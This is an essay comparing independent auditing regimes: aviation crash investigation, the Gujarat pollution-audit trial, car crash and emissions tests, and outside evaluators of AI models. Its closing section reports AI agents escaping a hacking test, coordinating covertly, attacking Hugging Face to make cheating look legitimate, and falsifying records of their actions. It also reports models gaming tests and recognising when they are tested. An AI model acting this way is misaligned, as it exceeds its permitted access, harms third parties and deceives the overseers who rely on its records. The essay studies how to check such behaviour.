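Independent accident investigation probably deserves much of the credit. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been separate from the FAA's parent department since 1975, and Congress funds it. The board can take charge of the wreckage and flight recorders and compel companies to produce documents and witnesses. Manufacturers and airlines lend it technical staff because it needs their knowledge, but the board writes the analysis and decides the probable cause. It publishes its report and much of the underlying evidence.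 Similar investigations of AI incidents would require comparable legal powers.

The NTSB makes recommendations but cannot order anyone to change a design. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it or the FAA. The law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, since the board's purpose is to prevent another accident rather than assign liability.

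Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed and built may take part. Indonesia and Ethiopia therefore led the MAX investigations, with help from the NTSB. In September 2019 the NTSB recommended better testing of systems like MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The FAA's summary of its MAX review addresses recommendations from the NTSB and the Indonesian investigators. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, limited how far it could move the stabiliser, and stopped it from activating repeatedly on a false reading.

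An investigation can only begin after something has gone wrong, and a thorough one takes time. Indonesia published its final report on the Lion Air crash on 25 October 2019, more than seven months after the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

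## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

The FAA relies on Boeing's employees partly because it has too few engineers of its own. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates factories in one of India's most industrialised states, had a similar shortage in the mid-1990s. It had fewer than 150 technical officers for more than 10,000 plants, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Fighting Pollution with Data* (2016). In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire outside auditors, but many of these auditors reported false readings. A randomised trial later tested what would happen if plants could no longer choose or pay their auditors.

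### Audits that cost less than the measurements

An auditor visited each plant three times a year, for about a day each time, and measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The report went to the plant and the board. The plant chose the auditor and negotiated the fee.

The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the board had to recertify it every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. The board could shut a plant that failed to file a report, or cut off its water and electricity.

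Audit prices suggest that these safeguards weren't working. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $850). Plants paid 24,000 on average, and some people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Factory owners then asked the court to abolish the audits because the board did nothing with them, but the court refused.

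### The trial

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the trial with the board in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and most of them made textiles. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and put 233, selected at random, under a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
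- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. They came unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

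Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants under the old system. The auditors there had no warning, and the board never saw the results. The researchers could therefore measure directly how far the auditors' reports were from the truth, which is rarely possible in audit markets. About six months after the last audits, they surveyed pollution at plants in both groups.

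### False reports and pollution

The legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler chimney, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded it. In the repeat readings, 59 percent did.

The auditors also placed 73 percent of plants just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, whereas the second team found only 19 percent in that range. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the second team would have found a similar cluster. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. Most likely, auditors often skipped the measurement and wrote down a number that would pass without attracting attention.

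Across all pollutants, the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit under the old system was 29 percentage points higher than the share the second team found. The new system reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, with auditors reporting 39 percent of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat readings.

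Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They believe the extreme readings were genuine, however, because those plants had long records of violations.

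The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed because the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of punishment, made most of the cuts in pollution. When the board's own inspectors found a plant exceeding a limit by less than half, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases, compared with over 70 percent for plants at more than ten times the limit. More honest reports probably reduced pollution because the board was already willing to punish the worst offenders.

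The researchers also tried increasing government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the trial's funders, gave preliminary results. Plants in this group received about 3.1 inspections a year instead of 1.4, and more than twice as many citations, but not significantly more of the costly penalties. Their pollution fell by about 0.10 standard deviations, which could have been chance. This estimate is too imprecise to show that better audits work better than more inspections, but the results suggest that finding more violations achieves little if no costly penalty follows.

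The researchers tentatively put the cost of the new audit system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They valued the reduction in pollution using the charges that China and Colombia impose on polluters, so the true benefit in Gujarat could be very different. The repeat readings cost about $180 per plant per year.

### Which change did the work

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The trial therefore shows that the package worked, but not that changing who pays the auditor would have been enough.

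Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants assigned to them. The new system therefore did not simply attract better auditors. It is also unlikely that higher pay improved the firms' work in general, since the extra income would have helped them at all their plants.

There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus mattered. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Nothing similar happened under the old system. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else may have changed that year. They also found tentative signs that auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a surprise repeat reading at one of their plants.

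Both clues concern checking the auditor's work and rewarding accuracy. The trial offers no comparable evidence on the separate effects of randomly assigning auditors or paying them centrally, although there are good reasons to think these changes helped.

### An auditor's sum

A simple calculation shows why the changes might need each other. All the numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a plant is over the limit, and its auditor can save 20,000 rupees by skipping the sampling and reporting that the plant complies. If the plant chooses its own auditor, a clean report also brings future work worth 50,000 rupees. An auditor caught lying loses its certificate, which is worth 300,000 rupees in future profits. Repeat readings raise the chance of being caught from 1 percent to 20 percent, assuming that a repeat reading always exposes a false report.

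| System | Future work from the plant | Saved on sampling | Expected loss from being caught | Net gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses, no repeat readings | 50,000 | 20,000 | 3,000 | +67,000 |
| Random assignment only | 0 | 20,000 | 3,000 | +17,000 |
| Repeat readings only | 50,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 | +10,000 |
| Both | 0 | 20,000 | 60,000 | −40,000 |

Random assignment removes the auditor's reward for pleasing the plant, but the auditor can still save money by inventing the numbers. Repeat readings make lying much riskier, but when the plant chooses the auditor, keeping a good client is still worth the risk. Auditors therefore profit from honest reporting only when the two measures are combined.

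The answer depends on the numbers assumed. If losing the certificate cost 400,000 rupees, repeat readings alone would be enough to deter false reports. But random assignment lowers the share of false reports the board has to catch to deter them. If losing the certificate cost 300,000 rupees, the board would have to catch more than 23 percent if plants chose their auditors, but only about 7 percent if it assigned them at random.

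With both changes in place, the plant could still bribe the auditor, but it would have to pay more than 40,000 rupees. A plant facing closure might consider that well worth paying. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that its effects might fade over time if auditors or plants start bribing the people who take the repeat readings.

The real trial set no penalty for inaccuracy in its first year, so auditors had to guess what would happen if a repeat reading differed from theirs. With the bonus, they knew how much money inaccuracy would cost them, and an auditor with ten plants would have lost 175,000 rupees by falling from the most accurate group to the least accurate.

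The calculation also leaves out reputation, which might make honesty profitable without any reform. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, measured the accuracy of 17 auditors that plants had hired under the old system. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, though the difference was statistically significant for only seven. The more accurate auditors seemed to earn more, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The researchers suggest that cleaner plants hired these auditors to show the board they had little to hide. The differences in pay are uncertain with so few auditors. Even if they are real, a market like this supports a few honest firms while the dirtiest plants hire other auditors.

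### Inspectors of supplier factories

Western brands often rely on private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Either the brand or the factory may pay for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2015) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. They also reported fewer when they had visited the factory before, when they had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

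The audits came from one large firm and covered 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2006, according to Human Rights Watch. The sample is much broader than two Indian cities, but the evidence is weaker because nobody assigned the payer at random and no second team checked what the inspectors had missed. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

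Some inspectors told Human Rights Watch that they were asked to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or by email and leave them out of the report. A brand that received only the report would not know about those findings.

### What changed after Enron

A public company in the United States chooses and pays the firm that audits its accounts. The energy trader Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen also sold Enron consulting and other services, and in 2000 it earned slightly more from these than from the audit.

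Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created a nonprofit board that decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates those firms' work and can fine them. It restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. It also moved the job of hiring the auditor from the company's managers to a committee of independent directors.

Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, wanted Congress to make companies change audit firms periodically. Congress required only that the partner in charge of the audit change every five years.

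These reforms made misconduct riskier for auditors and reduced the consulting income they could lose by upsetting a client. But the company still pays the auditor, and the auditor still has reason to want its contract renewed. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its own auditor.

Requiring plants to rotate auditors might not have helped much. Gujarat's old rules already required plants to change auditors after three years, and the auditors still invented readings. An auditor who must soon leave one client needs to attract another, and a reputation for leniency helps.

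Financial auditors also need time to learn a large company's books, and a newcomer may miss things, which is a good reason not to reassign them every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. They add that an audit firm has more to lose from a scandal when the market has only a few large auditors, but that recent American history shows this isn't enough to keep reports reliable.

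### What India did with the result

In January 2015 the Gujarat board adopted random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks by academic experts, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. 3ie, a nonprofit that pays for evaluations of development programmes, helped fund the trial.

It is less clear how well the permanent scheme has worked. *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat*, a later report by India's national auditor (CAG), examined 26 of the state's environmental audit reports. Only six calculated the total pollution a plant released into the air. Five of those got it wrong because the auditors had not converted the units for two of the gases, a kind of mistake that independence does not prevent.

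India's national government introduced Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. That March, 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant. The rules bar auditors from having financial or other ties to the companies they audit, and provide for random assignment, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But companies may also hire auditors themselves to check their own compliance, as Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and, surprisingly given that the Gujarat experiment took place in India, do not address the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its auditor.

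### Products without an instrument reading

J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the research network that ran the trial, suggests that adapted versions of the reforms would probably produce similar results in other audit markets. That may be too optimistic because, although other markets clearly have the same conflict of interest, part of the remedy depended on pollution being easy to measure.

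Who pays also seems to matter in credit rating, which involves far more judgement than a chimney reading. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

The repeat readings are harder to copy in biotech and AI testing. In Gujarat, a second team could use the same equipment at the same chimney within days, and a large gap between the readings was good evidence that the auditor had cheated or been careless. Repeating a two-year rat study takes another two years and hundreds more animals. Two honest teams testing an AI model for dangerous abilities may disagree because one is better at getting the model to show them.

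An accuracy bonus could even do harm in such cases. If two teams of testers earned more when their results agreed, a team that found a danger the other had missed would earn less. Both teams would have reason to report what they expected the other to report.

A regulator could instead check testers with cases whose answers it knows. Duflo and colleagues mention a proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly puts an extra $20 in a cash register to see whether the cashier reports it. In Gujarat this would have meant asking factories to pollute more. It would be easier to give a laboratory a disguised sample of a known poison, or an AI tester a model with a planted fault. These checks show whether a tester can find known kinds of problems, but not whether it would notice a new kind.

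Random assignment and central payment don't require anyone to know the right answer, so they should transfer more easily. Some proposals for funding AI auditors rest on this reasoning. But random assignment needs a supply of auditors who can do each other's work. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked at the plants, and more firms volunteered for the new system than it could use. In a field with few qualified testers, a random draw could send a chemical weapons specialist to examine a model's hacking abilities. A regulator could avoid this by drawing only from testers with the right expertise, or by choosing one directly.

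## Car crash and emissions tests run by outsiders

In Gujarat, a second team could check an auditor's reading by going back to the same chimney. Checking a carmaker can be even simpler, because anyone can buy the car. American carmakers certify their own models, and the regulator, NHTSA, tests only a random sample of them. It can order a recall if a model breaks the standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*. Private organisations have also published crash ratings since the 1990s. They cannot block a sale, but a company can lose customers over a bad rating.

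### How the crash testers work

Three insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, in 1959, and the insurance industry still supports it. IIHS issued its first crash ratings in 1995, according to its *Who we are*. Insurers pay out less when crashes injure fewer people, so their interests are close to those of drivers. Some proposals would give insurers a similar role in overseeing AI.

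IIHS buys the cars it crashes from dealers, like any customer, according to its *About our tests*. A manufacturer that wants a test outside the regular schedule reimburses IIHS for the car. Engineers rate each model good, acceptable, marginal or poor based on how far the structure pushed into the passenger compartment, what the sensors in the dummies recorded, and how the dummies moved. IIHS publishes its protocols, and its *Test protocols and technical information* includes computer drawings of some of the measuring tools.

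IIHS bases some ratings on crash tests that the manufacturer ran. For certain tests, an established company may send IIHS its own video, photographs and sensor data. IIHS checks this material, sets the rating, and then destroys everything except some summary figures, according to its *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024). Companies with no track record at IIHS can rarely use this route, and nobody can use it for headlights. The arrangement gets ratings to buyers sooner, but it prevents outsiders from ever reanalysing the data in the way that Mie and colleagues reanalysed the data on chlorpyrifos.

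Euro NCAP has rated cars in Europe since 1997, awarding up to five stars. Governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurance bodies back it. Its tests are in addition to the official approval that cars need before they go on sale in Europe. Each member organisation pays to test at least one model a year, and manufacturers can pay for tests of their own cars, according to Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*. If a model is already on sale, Euro NCAP generally buys it anonymously from dealers. If not, it picks cars at random from early production, either at the factory or from a list of vehicle numbers.

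Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) sets out penalties for specially prepared cars. If inspectors find a prototype part in a test car, Euro NCAP asks for a new test at the manufacturer's expense. For the company's next two models, it won't pick test cars from a list of vehicle numbers, and it waits at least a month after the first customers have received their cars.

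The rules on laboratories are weaker. Whoever pays for the test usually chooses the laboratory, though a brand can't use the same one for more than three tests in a row. A similar limit didn't keep auditors honest in Gujarat. But reporting a false crash result would be riskier than reporting a false audit, because a rival or a motoring club could buy the same model and crash-test it.

A manufacturer may also ask for a second test if its car does unexpectedly badly, and Euro NCAP then publishes the new result in place of the old one. The terms are much stricter than those for private retries on Chatbot Arena. The company must find the cause, change its production line, and recall or otherwise repair the cars it has already sold. In 2025 a seat latch failed during a test of the MG 3. MG redesigned the latch and took action on the affected cars on the road, according to Euro NCAP's *InReview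 2025*.

In the third quarter of 2025, 78 percent of new cars registered in the EU and UK had a valid Euro NCAP rating, and only 2 percent were models Euro NCAP had never tested (van Ratingen, 2025, *Euro NCAP and the New Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment*).

### The small-overlap test of 2012

By 2012 virtually every new car did well in IIHS's original frontal test, in which 40 percent of the car's width hits a barrier. But drivers of those cars were still dying in frontal crashes. In about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured them, only the car's front corner had hit something.

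Cars absorb a frontal impact mainly through structures in the middle half of the front end. When the corner of a car hits a tree or pole, the impact misses most of these structures and can push the front wheel back into the footwell. In the new test, IIHS ran a car at 40 mph into a rigid barrier that overlapped a quarter of the car's width on the driver's side.

IIHS began with 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars and published the results in August 2012. Insurance Journal reported that the Acura TL and Volvo S60 rated good, the Infiniti G acceptable, four cars marginal, and the Mercedes-Benz C-Class, Audi A4 and two Lexus models poor. All of the cars were legally on sale, and their makers had a reputation for engineering.

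Manufacturers responded quickly, though no law required them to. By June 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then rated good, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). They most often strengthened the passenger compartment, sometimes with a different material or a few extra millimetres of thickness. Only about 10 percent of vehicles rated good when the programme started. By 2023 virtually all did, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

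Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, examined whether drivers of better-rated cars were less likely to die in frontal crashes, using crashes that American police recorded between 2012 and 2020. For each rating, they divided the number of drivers killed by the number involved in crashes. Drivers of cars rated good were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11 percent for cars rated acceptable and 5 percent for those rated marginal, though the 5 percent difference could have been due to chance.

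The 12 percent probably understates the benefit in the kind of crash the test imitates. Federal data don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the study had to include every kind of frontal crash. If small-overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and the whole benefit came from them, a good rating would roughly halve a driver's risk of dying in one.

The cars rated good may also have been safer in other ways. Teoh and Monfort adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the type and weight of the vehicle, and the number of vehicles in the crash, but they do not list the car's age or its other safety equipment among their controls. The institute that runs the test also produced the study. Even so, few safety tests have been checked in this way against deaths in ordinary use, and the food and pesticide studies have no comparable check.

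### The side that IIHS didn't test

IIHS tested the driver's side first because every car has a driver. In 2016 it ran the same crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had rated good on the driver's side. One would have rated good, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

The Toyota RAV4 did worst, with the structure intruding up to 13 inches further on the passenger side than on the driver side and a door coming open. The Nissan Rogue's structure intruded 10 inches further on the passenger side, and its door hinge pillar tore off. Engineers could see that these two cars had different structures on the left and right. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their passenger sides were also substantially weaker, so an inspection would not have found the problem.

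Some of the difference between the driver and passenger sides had innocent causes. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side in any car, and IIHS had itself encouraged companies to fix that side first if that let them improve more models quickly.

A further comparison suggests that the choice of test was mainly responsible. IIHS also ran its older 40-percent test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so a company selling worldwide has to make both sides strong. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and several companies strengthened only the side they expected it to test.

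IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, five years after the driver's side, and most cars now rate good there too.

### How a road test exposed Volkswagen

Car buyers have less reason to care about exhaust than about crash protection, because other people breathe most of the exhaust. A consumer rating would therefore put less pressure on a company to clean up its engines. American regulators instead set legal limits on emissions and certify cars based on a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds.

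In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, asked for road tests of diesel cars sold in the United States. Tests in Europe had found that diesels emitted more nitrogen oxides, which are harmful air pollutants, on the road than in the laboratory. According to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), ICCT hoped the American cars would show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. It therefore had no obvious reason to want the high emissions that the tests found.

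Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. In the spring of 2013 they tested three cars: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. Each car carried a portable instrument that measured its exhaust as it drove. The five routes covered a Los Angeles highway, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

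The two Volkswagens then took the official test at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these nitrogen oxide emissions:

| Car | Official laboratory test | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
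| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

The team had ruled out some ordinary explanations. It checked the portable instrument's readings against those of the laboratory's equipment on the Passat. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, since engines usually emit more when they start cold. None of the three cars had shown a fault code. On its long journey, the Passat averaged six times the limit, yet it met the standard on some flat stretches under cruise control.

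Thompson and colleagues referred to the cars only as Vehicles A, B and C, and warned that three cars were too few to support wider conclusions. They found a large discrepancy but could not establish its cause. The BMW's results showed that a diesel could meet the limit in most driving.

The team presented its data at a workshop in March 2014 and published the full report that May. California's regulator then took up the investigation. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, credits ICCT with starting the work, the university with investigating, and the regulator with having "carried the torch". Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. On 3 September 2015 its engineers admitted to the regulator that the cars contained a "defeat device", software that reduced emissions properly only when it detected an official test.

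The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California regulator issued a notice of violation on 18 September, 16 months after the university's report. Volkswagen appointed a new chief executive a week later. In January 2016, the Justice Department sued Volkswagen and the regulators rejected the company's proposed repair.

The university could measure a car's exhaust without Volkswagen's permission, but it needed a regulator to demand the software, question the engineers and order a recall. The EPA already had reason to be wary of Volkswagen. It had sued the company over defeat devices on four 1973 models, and Volkswagen settled for $120,000.

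### A test that everyone knows in advance

Because the official emissions test was public, Volkswagen could write software to recognise it, and the university could run the same test on the same cars and show that they passed. Those passes made the road readings hard to explain away.

Companies also design for published crash tests, but with a better outcome. A driver whose RAV4 hits a tree gets the full benefit of the stronger left side, because steel works the same way in a test and in a real crash. Volkswagen's cars had low emissions mainly when they were on test rollers. The danger of a misleading test result is greater when a product can detect a test, as some AI models apparently can.

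The simplest remedy testers have tried is to replace a test once nearly every vehicle passes it. In 2003 about one in five vehicles earned a good rating in IIHS's side test. The share eventually reached 99 percent, yet side impacts still accounted for 23 percent of deaths among people in passenger vehicles, according to IIHS. In 2021 the institute introduced a test with a heavier barrier and a higher speed, which together raised the crash energy by 82 percent.

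IIHS dropped its whiplash test in 2022 for the same reason. Jalopnik reports that insurance claims then showed people in cars with good ratings were still hurting their necks, so IIHS designed a new version with a second, faster impact. Of the first 18 small SUVs tested, four were rated good and three poor, according to The Drive's *New IIHS Whiplash Crash Test Could Save Your Neck* (2026).

This approach depends on insurance claims and crash records. IIHS's *Using real-world crash data to develop new crash tests* describes how the institute looks for serious crashes that its ratings miss and designs a test around them. But the institute can only design such a test after people have been hurt, and manufacturers then need years to redesign their cars.

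Euro NCAP is trying to find weaknesses earlier by varying its tests. Its 2026 rules for automatic braking add slight variations on the standard situations, such as a narrower overlap with the vehicle ahead. It has also begun driving cars for 2,000 kilometres in several countries to check whether they read speed limits correctly. There are now too many possible situations to test them all on a track, so Euro NCAP relies partly on the self-certification it was meant to supplement. Manufacturers predict how their cars will perform, partly from their own simulations, and Euro NCAP verifies the predictions. For the effects of weather and visual clutter, it relies on what manufacturers declare.

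Measuring emissions on the road was the obvious remedy. An EU working group was already preparing to add road tests to the official approval process before the Volkswagen scandal broke. Members of that group supplied much of the data for ICCT (2014), which analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) reports that West Virginia University later ran road and laboratory tests on five Fiat Chrysler vehicles.

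Road tests vary from drive to drive, which makes them hard for a car's software to detect but also makes emissions limits harder to enforce. The Passat's readings ranged from 5 to 20 times the limit depending on the route. An excess that large is strong evidence of a violation on any road, but if a car exceeded the limit by 30 percent, its maker could plausibly blame the hills or the traffic.

Carder and colleagues also suggested laboratory tests with "surprise" driving cycles, or cycles that regulators update periodically. Manufacturers could reasonably object that they can't design a car to meet a standard they haven't seen. To address this, a regulator could publish the range of speeds, temperatures and gradients in advance, draw the test from that range at random, and release it afterwards so that others could repeat it. Manufacturers would then know what conditions their cars had to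 handle, but not exactly when or how they would be tested.

Surprise tests work only if someone runs enough of them. Five years after Volkswagen confessed, ICCT (2020) called for more measurements of real driving emissions, partly because there might be other unidentified defeat devices.

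## Outside evaluators inside AI companies and the 2026 OpenAI investigation

Outsiders can examine an unreleased AI model only if its developer allows it, whereas anyone can buy a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust. The leading developers now give a handful of organisations this access. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do and what risks they pose. Apollo Research looks for signs that models scheme against the people overseeing them, and Redwood Research works on ways to keep control of models that do. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, builds tools for studying how models behave. The British and American governments have their own testers, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI.

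### From short tests to a desk in the building

METR published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Since then, it has worked mostly in partnership with developers, though it tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their makers' involvement.

At first, evaluators usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. In April 2025, METR complained that it had been given little time to test OpenAI's o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still saw o3 manipulate tests in its own favour, and warned that testing a model's abilities before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

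Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why more time would not have been enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and testing the model alone can't reveal those. Finally, a model may behave better when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Apollo was seeking deeper access for itself, but events that summer had supported its argument. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no pre-release test would have covered it.

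By early 2026 several companies were letting METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

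### The terms of the August inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents, which means that each one pursued its task over many steps without a person directing it. Some of them got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail:

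- The team worked at OpenAI for six days, in three visits. The original plan was for two days.
- It spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.
- It read about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used. It could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself, and it could not run the main model involved.
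- OpenAI placed the period from 26 June to 13 July in scope. Nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later.
- METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.
- METR could describe the scope and terms of its work. OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public, and METR could tell readers if a redaction mattered to its conclusions.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigating such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

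The agreement excluded any assessment of how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, how OpenAI had investigated it, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. The team also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the dates the investigation covered.

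The team found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how to make cheating on the test look legitimate. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but the team found none that tried to alert a human.

### Checking whether the records were complete

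OpenAI initially chose the transcripts. On the first visit it supplied about 80, then about 200 more when the team asked. To check how much was missing, the team took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could match only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

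OpenAI then invited the team back and gave it about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time OpenAI selected them with a simple search that the team could understand and check. When the team repeated its test, it traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact step at which an agent wrote them, and found a likely author for nearly all the rest.

The fuller set changed the findings. The team discovered only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some records of their own actions. It found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. All the cases it noticed were small experiments, but it could not rule out better-hidden cases.

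OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the larger set 17 days after agreeing to the inquiry, whereas Roche took three and a half years to offer its full reports on Tamiflu. But the team's first draft, written after the two days originally planned, would have rested on less than half of the evidence. Outsiders who depend on a company for records need a way to estimate what they haven't received, and many will have no source as convenient to sample as a message board.

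### An OpenAI model as the reader

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that language models process. Three people could not have read them in six days, so the team used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol.

These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and people could check only a fraction of them. The team caught several mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised a deceptive submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and said the team could not rule out that the model had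 lied.

This weakens some findings more than others. The number of agents that posted on the board is fairly reliable, because the team could count them with an ordinary text search. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less reliable, because it depends on a model noticing deception and reporting honestly about models much like itself. Having a different developer's model read a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send its confidential records to a competitor.

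METR thought a human researcher with enough time would have made fewer errors, but that it could not have completed the inquiry on this schedule without AI. That seems right, since METR published on 26 August, just over six weeks after the attack, while Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash took a year.

### What OpenAI's own report covered

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. METR had not seen it in advance, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope. Forlini (2026) compared the two documents for Fortune in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

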